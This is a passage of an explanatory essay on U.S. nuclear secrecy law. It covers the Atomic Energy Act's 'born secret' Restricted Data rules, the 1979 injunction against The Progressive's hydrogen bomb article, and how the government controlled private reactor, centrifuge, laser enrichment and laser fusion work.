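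The amendment history in the U.S. Code supports him. In 1992 Congress added a provision allowing the president to release data on the American stockpile if former Soviet states agreed to do the same, then repealed it two years later. Congress would have had little reason to grant such a limited power if it believed presidents could already release any Restricted Data they liked.

David Jonas disagrees. He is a former general counsel of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE that runs the weapons program. International Business Times' *Despite His Claims, Trump Didn't Have Power To Declassify Nuclear Weapons Docs* (2023) reports that Jonas relied on the "unitary executive theory", which holds that Congress cannot limit a president's control over the executive branch. If he is right, section 142 cannot bind the president.

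Supporters of presidential power often cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision about a worker's security clearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Permit Access to National Security Information* explains that the Court treated control over access to national security information as part of the president's role. It adds that Congress also has authority over national security and has often passed laws on classified information. The Federation of American Scientists (2009) reported that Louis Fisher of the Law Library of Congress went further, concluding that nothing in *Egan* gives the president exclusive power over classified information.

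Wellerstein's reading of the statute is better, and Jonas's argument depends on a constitutional theory that no court has applied to Restricted Data. Wellerstein leaves open whether Congress could punish a president for releasing it. The courts could have considered the question after prosecutors charged Trump in 2023, because one of the documents at issue was marked Formerly Restricted Data, but a judge dismissed the case in 2024 on unrelated grounds.

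In practice, a president who wanted to release nuclear information could order the Secretary of Energy to approve it and dismiss a Secretary who refused, so the dispute matters most when a president bypasses the officials. Wellerstein points out that a genuine declassification would also leave records and change the guides, since it would apply to the same information in every other document.

### What DOE has released

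The Department of Energy used to compile a running list of its declassification decisions. Its *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946 to the Present* (2001) kept as much of each decision's original wording as possible, to show how much and what kind of information the government had released. Staff still had to use the proper classification guides when declassifying documents.

The eighth and last edition, RDD-8, is dated 1 January 2002. It covers about 55 years of decisions in 169 pages, or roughly three pages a year, though this is a crude measure of the pace because one line might declassify a whole subject or a single number. DOE marked this edition "Official Use Only" and did not publish it. It became public in 2009 after a Freedom of Information Act request, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002* (2009).

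A release can be narrow, as decisions from 2004 collected by the Federation of American Scientists show. In January DOE declassified "optical pumping" in one laser process for separating plutonium isotopes. In November it released information on deployed strategic warheads, but only as of 31 December 2003, so the decision did not cover figures for later years.

The public record has since become less complete. An earlier version of Part 1045 required the Department of Energy's *Annual Report on the Restricted Data Program* (2001), but the current version requires no such report. The federation's collection includes annual reports only up to 2010. According to Pfeiffer's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions* (2019), the latest public edition of the list was still the one from 2002 when Pfeiffer asked DOE for an up-to-date version.

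## Can the government stop a private citizen from publishing it?

The Atomic Energy Act lets the government prosecute someone for publishing Restricted Data or ask a court to forbid publication in advance. In 1979 it won a court order that kept an article about the hydrogen bomb out of a magazine for six months. The government dropped the case when a small newspaper printed much the same information.

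### The crimes and the power to seek an injunction

Suppose the student with her library books wants to publish her bomb calculation in a newspaper. The main crime she risks is communicating Restricted Data. The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* applies to anyone who has such data "lawfully or unlawfully", so it makes no difference that she worked the answer out herself.

She commits the crime only if she intends to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, or if she has "reason to believe" that someone will use the data to do either, even if she hopes nobody does. The foreign nation doesn't have to be an enemy.

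| Crime | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
| Communicating Restricted Data | Reason to believe that someone will use it in one of those ways | Ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
| Acquiring Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
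| Disclosure by an authorized person to an unauthorized one | Knowing, or having reason to believe, that the data is Restricted Data and the recipient is unauthorized | $12,500 fine |

The 1954 Act allowed the death penalty for the most serious of these crimes, but the maximum penalty is now life in prison. Merely reading the student's article is not a crime under the U.S. Code's *Receipt of Restricted Data* section, which applies only to people who intend to harm the United States or help another country.

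DOE officials told the House Committee on Government Operations in 1980 that the Act does not prohibit merely possessing Restricted Data. Quist doubted this, but if the officials were right, the student can keep her own notes. The committee concluded that the government could not require private citizens to submit their work for clearance. DOE's current rule requires a review before publication, but skipping that review is not one of the crimes in the table.

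The power to stop publication comes from a separate section, 42 U.S.C. § 2280. If DOE judges that someone is about to violate the Act, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction, an order forbidding the violation. The section applies to violations of any provision of the Act or its regulations, and it doesn't mention publishing or the press.

### Morland's article

In early 1979, Howard Morland, a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons, finished an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Zhang and Henderson write in *AI “Born Secret”?* that he had interviewed scientists and DOE employees and combined what he learned into an account that was not widely known. The government never claimed that he had seen classified documents. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, hoped the article would show that the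 country's security lay in open debate rather than secrecy.

On 27 February the managing editor, Samuel Day, sent DOE a copy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials concluded that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data. DOE's general counsel called the editors on 1 March and asked them not to publish. The next day an assistant secretary offered to help them rewrite the secret passages so the rest could be published. The magazine refused, and on 7 March its lawyer said it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order.

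The government sued the next day. The first judge disqualified himself, and the case went to Judge Robert Warren in Milwaukee. On 9 March he issued a temporary restraining order, which blocked publication of the article until he could hear arguments on a longer-lasting injunction.

Both sides filed sworn statements from scientists. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had led the theoretical work at wartime Los Alamos, swore for the government that the article described the essential design of the weapon. He did not believe that scientists outside the government's weapons programs knew it. Theodore Postol of Argonne National Laboratory gave a statement for the magazine, and one of his sources was an article on the hydrogen bomb that Bethe had published.

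*The United States vs. The Progressive* collects extracts from the affidavits, in which experts disagreed. One wrote that everything in Morland's article seemed to follow from well-known physical principles. Another answered that analyzing the published material would not necessarily lead anyone to all the essential principles. Both could be right, since a talented physicist might find the answer in public sources even if most physicists had not.

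To show that Morland's article was dangerous, the government also had to confirm that it was accurate. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, swore in a public affidavit that the article correctly described the bomb's basic principles in general terms. Jack Rosengren, a DOE consultant, added that it went far beyond earlier publications in identifying the type of design used in American weapons. Scientists at Argonne and at the Livermore weapons laboratory protested that the affidavits themselves seriously breached security, because DOE's rules forbade its experts to confirm or deny such articles. DOE replied that Rosengren's affidavit was unclassified.

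### Warren and the Pentagon Papers

Lawyers call an order that forbids publication in advance a prior restraint. American courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and the press. The Supreme Court acknowledged a narrow exception in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), when it remarked that a government at war could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships.

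Forty years later, in *New York Times v. United States*, the government tried to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. Six of the nine justices ruled against it. They agreed that the government had a heavy burden of proof and had not met it, but they disagreed about what would have been enough:

- Justice Potter Stewart required proof that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.
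- Justice William Brennan wanted proof that publication would inevitably, directly and immediately cause a disaster such as a nuclear holocaust. He rejected claims that it "could" or "might" do harm.
- Justice Byron White thought the government might have won if Congress had passed an "express and appropriately limited" law authorizing such orders.
- Justice Thurgood Marshall noted that Congress had twice refused to give the executive branch the power it was claiming.

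Stewart's wording became the test that both sides argued over in 1979. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, gave three reasons why the government should win this time. The Pentagon Papers covered history that was three to twenty years old, while Morland's article contained technical information about a current weapon. In 1971 the government had shown only that publication might embarrass the country. Warren called the third difference the most vital, which was that the government now had a specific statute passed by Congress.

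His account of the 1971 case was too simple. White wrote that he was confident the Pentagon Papers would substantially damage the public interest, but he still voted to let the newspapers print them. The statute was a better reason to treat the 1971 case differently, because White had said that a suitable law might change the result.

Warren accepted that the article was not a set of instructions. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because building one takes large industries and skilled scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. As an example, he cited the French physicists of the late 1930s, whose equation neglected a feature of the chain reaction that now seems elementary. No nuclear physicist noticed the omission for about a year. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American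 test, and Warren thought that even a delay could matter.

He then compared the two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but that error could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". He also saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear secrecy, and he concluded that printing them was comparable to revealing troop movements in wartime.

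The comparison is weak. An enemy can sink a troopship within days of learning when it sails, and the date no longer needs to be secret once the ship arrives. A country that read Morland's article would still need years of work, and the government could want the design kept secret indefinitely. Warren also wrote in his opinion only that the article "could possibly" help another country move faster, but in his formal findings he wrote that publication *will* cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

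His argument about unequal risks is more serious, since it is reasonable to take greater precautions against a catastrophe than against a reversible mistake. But while Stewart demanded near certainty of harm, this argument could justify censorship at a low probability if the harm were large enough. A judge could apply the same reasoning to many other subjects. In a brief that urged the magazine to consider the damage it might do, the Federation of American Scientists warned that recombinant DNA, the technology of combining genes from different organisms, might one day produce the same conflict.

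The federation also asked Warren to give the parties one more chance to settle. On the morning of 26 March he offered them a panel of five mediators: two weapons scientists, two representatives of the media, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. They did not agree by his deadline of two o'clock that afternoon, and Warren issued a preliminary injunction, which would hold until a full trial. The injunction covered only the Restricted Data in the article, so the magazine could have printed the rest.

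### How the secret got out

In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, partly because officials had declassified parts of two government reports and had inadvertently left the complete reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos scientific library for several years. According to Warren's second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979), the magazine argued that foreign governments could already have learned the essential concepts there, and that the government could not suppress what it had released itself. Warren heard the argument in a closed session, and the injunction stayed in force.

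The magazine also appealed, but the appeals court would not speed up the case. On 2 July the Supreme Court, with two justices dissenting, refused to order a faster hearing. The majority said the magazine had lost any right to one through its own delays. The appeals court heard the case on 13 September. By then the injunction had kept the article out of print for almost six months.

Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who had been following the dispute, sent a letter about hydrogen bomb design to three members of Congress and several newspapers on 27 August. The House Committee on Government Operations found that it disclosed substantially the same Restricted Data as Morland's article. DOE tried to warn everyone who had received a copy. When the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, seemed about to print the letter, the Justice Department sued its publisher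 in a formally separate case that grew out of the first. It won a temporary restraining order on 15 September.

The *Madison Press Connection*, a newspaper in the same city as *The Progressive*, was neither a known recipient of the letter nor covered by either order. It learned of the order against the students and published the letter the next day. On 17 September the government announced it was abandoning both cases because there was no longer a secret to protect. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the magazine's appeal on 1 October without deciding it (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November.

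A final settlement in September 1980 released about 95 percent of the court papers that were still secret. Warren announced that the government would not prosecute anyone under the Atomic Energy Act over the affair. He refused to erase his orders from the record. The magazine and its codefendants had to pay their own legal costs of about $250,000.

### What the case settled

The case settled very little law. Warren decided that "communicates, transmits or discloses" includes publishing in a magazine, and that the Act was neither too vague nor too broad as applied to Morland. No higher court reviewed either point. Parker (2009) writes in the First Amendment Encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that the opinion still provides precedent for later decisions. The House committee called its value as precedent unclear, which is the safer description. A district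 court's preliminary ruling binds no other court, though another judge may find Warren's reasoning persuasive.

Warren also never ruled directly on whether private ideas are born secret. The government had argued that it did not matter whether parts of the article were Morland's own work. Warren's decision fits that position, and the House committee thought he had arguably accepted it. But he first satisfied himself that the article contained vital concepts that the public did not have. Read literally, the Act did not require him to check this, because even published information stays restricted until the government releases it.

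The government nevertheless treated the case as a success. In June 1980 DOE told Congress that it had achieved "court enforcement" of the Act in both suits, and that only "unfortunate factual developments" had let the information out. Representative Paul McCloskey told DOE officials that the law had not worked, since it had failed to suppress anything, and asked whether the threat of the law was a more useful weapon than the law itself. DOE's deputy general counsel, Eric Fygi, answered that this "may very well be true".

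Fygi's answer fits the evidence better than DOE's letter. The government could stop one identified publisher as long as nobody else had the information. Once Hansen had mailed copies around the country, officials would have needed an order against every newspaper that might get one. By suing, the government had also drawn attention to the secret and confirmed that Morland had found it.

### Is the born secret reading constitutional?

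The government's best argument is to defend the Act as a narrow law about dangerous weapon designs, without defending the whole definition of Restricted Data. Congress identified the subject, authorized injunctions and made disclosure a crime only when someone intends harm or has reason to expect it. A judge must still examine the evidence before granting an injunction. In 1979 the government asked to remove certain technical passages, not to ban criticism of nuclear policy. On this view, Congress had supplied the limited authorization that White found missing in the Pentagon Papers case, and courts should defer to its judgment about the danger.

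Under this argument, the author's sources might not matter, because a workable bomb design helps a foreign government equally whether it came from Los Alamos or from a student. The government told Warren that Congress made such information secret from the moment it was created so that officials would have time to judge its importance before it spread.

Critics of the born secret reading object first that the Act covers too much. *The Progressive*'s lawyers said that Congress had chosen the most drastic method by banning communication of everything within the definition of Restricted Data, even what many people already know. They also called the Act unfairly vague, because a private citizen cannot know what the government has declassified. The press lawyer Floyd Abrams told the House committee that the government should have to prove that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and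 irreparable harm. He called it "constitutionally unacceptable" to restrain or punish someone merely because the material belongs to a restricted category.

The Act's history also supports this side. White asked for an *express* law, but Mary Cheh found that Congress had been highly ambiguous about whether it meant to control private ideas at all. In 1973, the law professors Harold Edgar and Benno Schmidt had similarly found nothing in the Act's legislative history to show whether Congress thought that publishing something counted as communicating it. Judges usually hesitate to find a power to censor in a law that leaves such questions open.

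The two sides also relied on different cases about public information. The magazine cited *United States v. Heine* (1945), in which an appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of a man who had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry. He had compiled them from magazines, catalogs, conversations and other sources that anyone could lawfully use. The government cited later decisions holding that a leak does not make a secret public, and that names in an official file do not become public because an expert can guess them. Those decisions concerned the government's own information, so they are poor guides to what the student may say about her own work. *Heine* is closer to her situation, although the court was interpreting a different statute and did not have to consider a new weapon design.

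The "reason to believe" requirement could limit the Act, but Warren gave it little force. Zhang and Henderson observe that once he had found the information potentially harmful, he seems to have assumed that the editors had reason to believe it would do harm. DOE had also warned the editors in person before they decided to publish. If such a warning is enough to prove "reason to believe", the government can create that element of the crime by warning a publisher.

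The critics are right that the broad reading would be very hard to reconcile with the First Amendment, because it would let the government punish someone for repeating harmless or widely known facts about reactors. The government's narrower argument is stronger. A court might well uphold an order against publishing a detailed, practical weapon design that was not already publicly known. But the court would be relying on evidence of harm, as in any other prior restraint case, and the information's "born secret" status would add little. The House committee withheld judgment on the dispute in December 1980 because the newly released court papers had not arrived before its deadline.

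### The student who designed a bomb

The best-known private bomb design came three years before Morland's article. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. He wanted to show that an ordinary physics student could do it, and that the government therefore needed to guard plutonium more carefully.

Writers often add that the government classified his paper. Zhang and Henderson write that the government classified it and made it illegal to distribute under the Atomic Energy Act. But they cite no classification decision, court order or official statement, so the claim should count as unproven.

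The claim may also confuse two different events. On the born secret reading, any Restricted Data in the paper was classified at once. Officials could separately have decided that the paper contained Restricted Data, or asked Phillips or Princeton to keep it private, without a court order. If the government had obtained one, Warren would probably have known of it, yet in 1979 he believed his own injunction would be the first of its kind.

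No one appears to have been prosecuted for publishing nuclear information they worked out independently. The House committee reported that, before *The Progressive*, the only published court decisions on the crime of communicating Restricted Data involved espionage. The 1980 settlement ended the threat of charges against Morland, Hansen and their publishers. Jonathan Toebbe pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiring to communicate Restricted Data about submarine reactors, but he was a Navy engineer who had taken the information from his work.

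## What happened to private work on reactors, enrichment and fusion?

After 1954, private companies entered the peaceful industries that the definition of Restricted Data covers, and the government treated each industry differently. It released most of what it knew about power reactors but shut companies out of gas centrifuge work. Later it classified parts of a laser enrichment process with the owners' agreement, and it let a small Michigan company pursue laser fusion under a contract that kept the work secret.

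These companies had more to lose than Howard Morland, who needed only a magazine willing to print his article. A company that hoped to sell reactors or enriched uranium needed patents, licenses, customers and often government data. Officials could bargain over those things, and they never took any of these companies to court over Restricted Data.

### Power reactors

For several years after the war, American companies could work on reactors only as contractors to the AEC. In August 1948 the AEC opened most research in the physical and biological sciences to anyone, but not research on the fission process or on any element heavier than thorium. Richard Hewlett observed in his study for the House Committee on Government Operations that this ruled out open work on uranium, plutonium or reactor development.

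James Beckerley, the AEC's director of classification, told Congress in 1953 that reactor data were "born" classified because reactors could make material for bombs and propel military vessels, and because the data could reveal how much bomb material the country could produce. But he saw no point in keeping American data secret once another country had published the same information. He called releasing such data the minimum, and he also hoped to publish what a reactor core could do, such as how long its fuel lasted, without revealing exactly how engineers had achieved it.

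Oscar Ruebhausen, who chaired a New York bar committee on atomic energy, wanted a much bigger change. He complained that the government had fenced off "an entire science, a wholly new industry" but had done nothing similar to electronics, chemistry or aircraft manufacturing, which he thought mattered just as much to national security.

The 1954 Act let companies see Restricted Data in specified categories if they followed the AEC's security rules. Because every company with access had signed a contract or an access agreement, the AEC controlled all the Restricted Data of the 1950s. It could therefore put off deciding whether a reactor design that a company had developed entirely on its own was secret.

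In August 1955 the United Nations held a conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The United States, Britain, France, Canada and the Soviet Union presented reactor research that they had kept secret, and the Americans exhibited a working reactor. Under Beckerley's rule, the other countries' papers gave American officials a reason to release more of their own.

Reactor companies could eventually use and publish most of their technology, subject to licensing and export rules. The government kept narrower secrets, such as the design of naval reactors. The access rules in the Code of Federal Regulations still set apart information that could be used to calculate how much plutonium the government's Hanford and Savannah River plants could make.

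Hewlett thought that by then power reactor technology mattered to security mostly because of commercial competition and Cold War prestige, and that losing a trade secret in such a fast-moving field would not endanger the country. This understates the danger Beckerley had described, since a power reactor still makes plutonium. But to run a reactor, a country also needs fuel, equipment and a large industrial site, and governments can watch for all of these even after the technical papers are public.

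### Gas centrifuges

Enrichment increases the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium as a gas, which partly separates the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. In 1960 the United States relied on another method, gaseous diffusion, which required enormous plants. Officials feared that centrifuges would produce bomb material more cheaply, in buildings small enough to hide.

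Several American companies wanted to begin centrifuge research that year. The AEC felt it could not simply refuse, because private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent work and the government wanted American firms to win the international market. To control the technology abroad, the United States asked West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their centrifuge research, and both agreed. To control it at home, the AEC offered companies access permits.

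Under these permits, a company could see the AEC's secret centrifuge data if it protected them, shared its own technical results and licensed its inventions to the government. The AEC's staff soon noticed that a company with no interest in the government's data would have no reason to accept these terms. In April 1961 the AEC therefore applied the terms to private centrifuge work "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data information is desired". As Hewlett points out, the AEC was implying that private centrifuge research would inevitably produce Restricted Data.

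By the autumn of 1963 the classification staff doubted that this was enough. Some companies had contracts abroad for nuclear devices that seemed to fall outside the permit categories. Others were developing commercial equipment that could also help someone produce bomb material. Many of their scientists and engineers had worked on secret AEC projects, and the staff worried that declassifying the commercial uses would encourage more people to take such ideas to private industry.

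In July 1964 the AEC staff proposed a new regulation, Part 26. It would have covered Restricted Data from any source, including a person who had never taken part in a government atomic program, and would have required the owner to get permission before sharing it. The AEC's contractors were by then far ahead of private industry, so the staff also proposed to cut off companies' access to the government's centrifuge data. Companies could have continued on their own under Part 26.

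The staff had considered forbidding private individuals to share or receive any centrifuge data. They rejected the idea because it would raise "in the sharpest focus" the question of whether the government was taking people's property without due process or compensation. Franklin Parks, an AEC lawyer, concluded that the government would owe the owners nothing, because it would be acting reasonably to protect national security. The Atomic Industrial Forum, which represented the nuclear industry, objected that companies would have to give the AEC their trade secrets to get permission, and that in their experience the AEC did not always keep such secrets from competitors.

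Part 26 never took effect. Justice Department officials doubted that the Act authorized it and accepted a version only on condition that the AEC delete the references to criminal penalties. When the AEC published the proposal in 1967, the American Civil Liberties Union called it a prior restraint, and the New York City Bar Association also found it unconstitutional. In response to complaints that the rule was vague, the AEC's lawyers defined the secret subjects more precisely, but other staff then objected that precise definitions left loopholes.

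The AEC also considered "no-fund" contracts, in which no money changed hands but the company agreed to secrecy. Its general counsel objected that it was "very unorthodox" to make private people sign contracts, since a government normally acts by issuing rules and orders. Terms negotiated separately with each company might also treat similar companies unequally. In January 1969 the commissioners sent the legal questions out for more study, and the five-year effort ended.

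In 1967 the AEC decided to stop private centrifuge work because the technology might spread, and it left further development to its own contractors. European research continued in secret. In 1970 West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain agreed to build centrifuge plants together, so European companies entered a business from which the AEC had excluded American ones.

### Laser enrichment

Lasers offer another way to separate uranium isotopes, because a laser tuned to a precise color can affect one isotope while leaving another mostly alone. In 1972 the AEC published a notice telling "any person" working on isotope separation to contact the agency after demonstrating a process, so that it could explain what was classified. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, then director of DOE's Office of Classification, later cited this notice to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) as part of "a long history"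 of officials approaching private researchers.

The best-known private process is SILEX, short for Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation. Silex Systems, an Australian company, began developing it in 1992. USEC, an American enrichment company, bought the rights to evaluate and develop it in 1996. DOE announced in a Federal Register notice on 26 June 2001 that the Secretary of Energy had classified "certain elements" of the process as privately generated Restricted Data. The notice is a few sentences long and does not identify those elements.

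Steven Aftergood, who wrote the federation's newsletter, Secrecy News, reported the decision there the same day in *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001). Officials told him they wanted to protect the details because SILEX could enrich uranium for weapons as well as for power plants. One called the classification process "non-adversarial" and said the owners would not contest it. Aftergood still called the decision a "highly unusual infringement on freedom of speech".

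That criticism is weaker for SILEX than for Morland's article. The companies wanted to enrich uranium, which they could do without publishing their methods. They might well have treated the same details as trade secrets anyway.

In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a SILEX plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, even though the technology was classified. FAS says that it and other arms control advocates had argued that the process carried distinctive proliferation risks. The company never built the plant, but secrecy does not appear to have been the main obstacle. Breakthrough Journal's *Will Laser Enrichment Be the Future of Nuclear Fuel?* describes laser enrichment as still commercially unproven despite extensive work since the 1980s, and attributes the commercial risk to the uncertain cost of a first plant.

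### Was SILEX the first case?

Aftergood has given different accounts of how often the government has used the Atomic Energy Act to classify privately held information. In 2001 he wrote that it had not done so for more than twenty years, which implies that it had done so earlier. *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* (Aftergood 2007) called SILEX "the rarest of birds". He later described SILEX as the first and only case, then published a correction through FAS after hearing from two DOE officials. Weston-Dawkes remembered at least one other case, involving a different kind of laser enrichment. Bryan Siebert, a former director of the same DOE office, recalled that officials had classified some of KMS Fusion's laser fusion technology in the early 1970s.

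DOE's figures suggest the practice was once fairly common. In 1979 it renewed secrecy orders on 76 privately owned patent applications. The next year it told the House Committee on Government Operations that all the private applications then under its orders contained Restricted Data. Some of the owners may have had access to government secrets, so the number of wholly independent inventions could be much smaller.

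DOE also classified a paper that Harvard student Dmitri Rotow wrote in 1978 after finding a weapons document in the public library at Los Alamos. Aftergood would exclude cases like Rotow's and Morland's because the government already had the information and had classified it.

SILEX was the first use of the formal procedure that DOE adopted in 1998, which involves a decision by the Secretary and a public notice. Officials had classified private inventions for decades before that without telling the public.

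### Laser fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, a process also used in hydrogen bombs. Most peaceful fusion research in the 1960s used magnetic fields to hold the hot fuel, and the United States had declassified that work in 1958. Laser fusion instead heats and compresses a tiny pellet of fuel with lasers until it releases a small burst of energy. Some of the physics also applies to hydrogen bombs, and the AEC automatically classified any possible military application of atomic energy.

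Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, became interested in lasers after the AEC sent him to a fusion conference organized by the Soviet Union in 1968. The AEC showed no interest when he described his ideas to it, according to Scienceline (2015). He did some theoretical studies with Defense Department money, then won the support of Keeve Siegel, a former physics professor who ran KMS Industries in Ann Arbor, Michigan.

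In October 1969, when he thought he had solved the problem, Brueckner told the government what he was doing. He recalled in an oral history published by the American Institute of Physics (AIP) that he went to the AEC's headquarters to tell its director of classification.

In November Brueckner filed nine patent applications. Physics Today reported that the AEC promptly classified them as Secret Restricted Data but allowed theoretical calculations to continue. Brueckner told the magazine he could not openly discuss the technical content, and described his invention as "a theoretical idea only", with some support from computer calculations.

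Neither Brueckner nor Siegel had known that the AEC's weapons laboratories were secretly working on the same approach. The laboratories opposed KMS's work, which put the AEC in an awkward position because it was deciding what a company could do in competition with its own scientists. But KMS was less independent than an inventor working only from public sources, because Brueckner had used military funding and had done classified consulting for KMS before the fusion project.

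The AEC dealt with KMS through a no-cost contract, the kind of arrangement its general counsel had criticized two years earlier. The company paid for its own research, and the contract gave the AEC a legal basis for controlling what KMS disclosed. The AEC had to negotiate because it lacked a general procedure for such cases, which Hewlett notes Part 26 would have provided.

Other scientists were already catching up. In November 1970, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC, 1970) acknowledged that American scientists outside its program, and some in other countries, were doing extensive work on laser fusion. Some seemed to be following the same paths as American weapon designers, which took their work into classified areas. The AEC asserted that the rules applied to all American citizens, whether or not the government sponsored their work. It had no such authority over foreign scientists, who could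 publish what American companies had to keep secret.

A panel that the Atomic Energy Commission had set up to review the problem finished its work in May 1971. Its *Final Report of the Laser Classification Panel* (1971) outlined a basis for relaxing the policy through "gradual declassification".

The House Committee on Government Operations says that the AEC *classified* the crucial concepts of laser fusion, including implosion (the inward compression of the fuel), in 1972. It almost certainly meant *declassified*. Its own account shows that one of Brueckner's applications was under a secrecy order from October 1970, and it cites a 1974 *Scientific American* article in which government scientists discussed the subject openly.

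In May 1974 KMS detected neutrons from a laser-compressed pellet, a sign of a small amount of fusion. This was the first published success of its kind, but the result was far below KMS's prediction and close to what the government laboratories expected, so the AEC treated it as evidence for its own designs. KMS sought government money to continue, and it closed in 1990.

Declassification remained gradual. Around 1980, Hugh DeWitt and Ray Kidder, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, sent the regents of the University of California a memo about declassifying the government's laser fusion program. DOE immediately classified the memo. In December 1993, more than two decades after the panel had recommended gradual declassification, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced the release of much of what was still secret about the field.

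### Patents and compensation

A patent normally gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing the invention, which is hard to reconcile with a law that makes some inventions secret. The Act forbids patents on anything useful only in an atomic weapon. If an invention also has other uses, the inventor can patent it, but the patent gives no rights over its use in weapons. Inventions for enriching uranium or propelling ships can therefore be private property even while they are Restricted Data.

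The rule against weapon patents applied even to the government's own inventions. Between 1944 and 1946, officials filed 25 patent applications from the Manhattan Project and kept them in sealed packages. Officials from DOE and the Patent Office opened the packages in 1979, and DOE then abandoned the applications because the rule barred patents on their contents, which remained Restricted Data.

Private inventors must disclose some nuclear inventions to DOE even if they don't seek a patent. As the House Committee on Government Operations described the law in 1980, anyone who invented something useful for producing nuclear material or atomic energy had to apply for a patent or send DOE a complete description within six months. If they applied for a patent, the Patent Office had to give DOE access to the application, and DOE could request a secrecy order. Either way, DOE could decide that the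 invention contained Restricted Data. DOE's secrecy orders on privately owned applications lasted 11 years on average.

Brueckner waited almost ten years for a favorable ruling on one of his patent applications. He filed it in July 1970, for fuel pellets for controlled fusion. A secrecy order followed in October and lasted four years. After it ended, a patent examiner rejected his claims on the grounds that the invention was useful only in an atomic weapon. Brueckner appealed with the support of DOE, the department responsible for nuclear weapons. In June 1980 the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals reversed the rejection because the pellets clearly had other uses.

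The Act compensates inventors in several situations:

- If the Act revoked an existing patent on a weapon, the owner can claim "just compensation".
- If the government finds a patent important enough to license to others without the owner's consent, the owner receives a reasonable royalty.
- If the government gives another country Restricted Data based on a private patent application, it must compensate the owner. An owner who thinks the amount too low receives 75 percent of it and can sue for more.
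- An inventor with no other claim can apply for an award.

The Act does not provide compensation solely because the government classified an invention as Restricted Data. An inventor under a secrecy order can seek damages under the Invention Secrecy Act, but one who never applied for a patent has no secrecy order on which to base a claim.

Few people have succeeded with such claims. By 1980 the board that hears them had considered 40 applications, of which only two sought compensation for secrecy orders. The board found one without merit, and the government settled the other for $120,000 and received all rights to the invention. Eric Fygi, DOE's deputy general counsel, told the committee that the two laws provided the tools needed to prevent unfair losses. Two claims in more than thirty years are weak evidence for that, because inventors may have filed so few either because secrecy rarely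 cost them much or because they saw little chance of being paid.

### The rules for companies now

Fusion companies that use magnetic fields have the clearest position under DOE's current rules, because DOE presumes that their technology is unclassified. A company that uses lasers can't rely on that presumption. It can draw on everything DOE has declassified since the 1970s, but any new result that reveals weapon physics could still be Restricted Data.

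Enrichment is the main exception to the openness of civilian nuclear power. As of August 2026, the access permit rules in the Code of Federal Regulations still applied the special terms for isotope separation "irrespective of whether access to DOE's restricted data information is desired". This wording is almost the same as in 1961. The AEC never managed to issue its broader rule, so this clause remains one of the few places where the government openly asserts control over companies that do not seek access to its secrets.

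Such a permit has demanding terms. The holder must license its enrichment inventions to the government and, if DOE asks, to other businesses, even foreign ones. It also gives up its royalties from the US government if anyone other than a federal agency provides commercial enrichment in the country, which private companies already do. Detailed centrifuge or diffusion data normally cost $25,000, and the permit does not guarantee that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission will license a plant.

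The isotope separation category describes only centrifuges and gaseous diffusion, so it does not clearly cover a company that develops a new laser process on its own. Like the owners of SILEX, such a company would have to report its invention to DOE or apply for a patent, and the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy could then classify it.

### What made control workable

The government controlled private work most smoothly when a company wanted something from it and could do business without publishing. The owners of SILEX needed an American license to enrich uranium, and they could sell fuel to future customers without publishing technical papers. The early reactor companies accepted secrecy because they wanted the AEC's data, and KMS needed permission to continue. But the AEC tried for five years to write a rule for companies that wanted nothing from it, and did not succeed.

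The outcome also depended on whether officials could separate the dangerous details from the useful ones. Beckerley could publish how long reactor fuel lasted and withhold how engineers had made it last. Officials could not do the same with centrifuges, because a machine that enriches uranium for a power plant can also enrich it for a bomb. The AEC could remove the risk from private centrifuge work only by keeping American companies out of it. In laser fusion, the dangerous and useful details overlapped only partly, and officials took more than twenty years to work out how much they could release.

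Foreign research weakened the AEC's control. The AEC could bind KMS to secrecy by contract, but it had no such power over laboratories in other countries, and each foreign publication made the restrictions on American companies harder to justify. American diplomats persuaded two other governments to keep their centrifuge work secret, but those governments still developed the technology for themselves.

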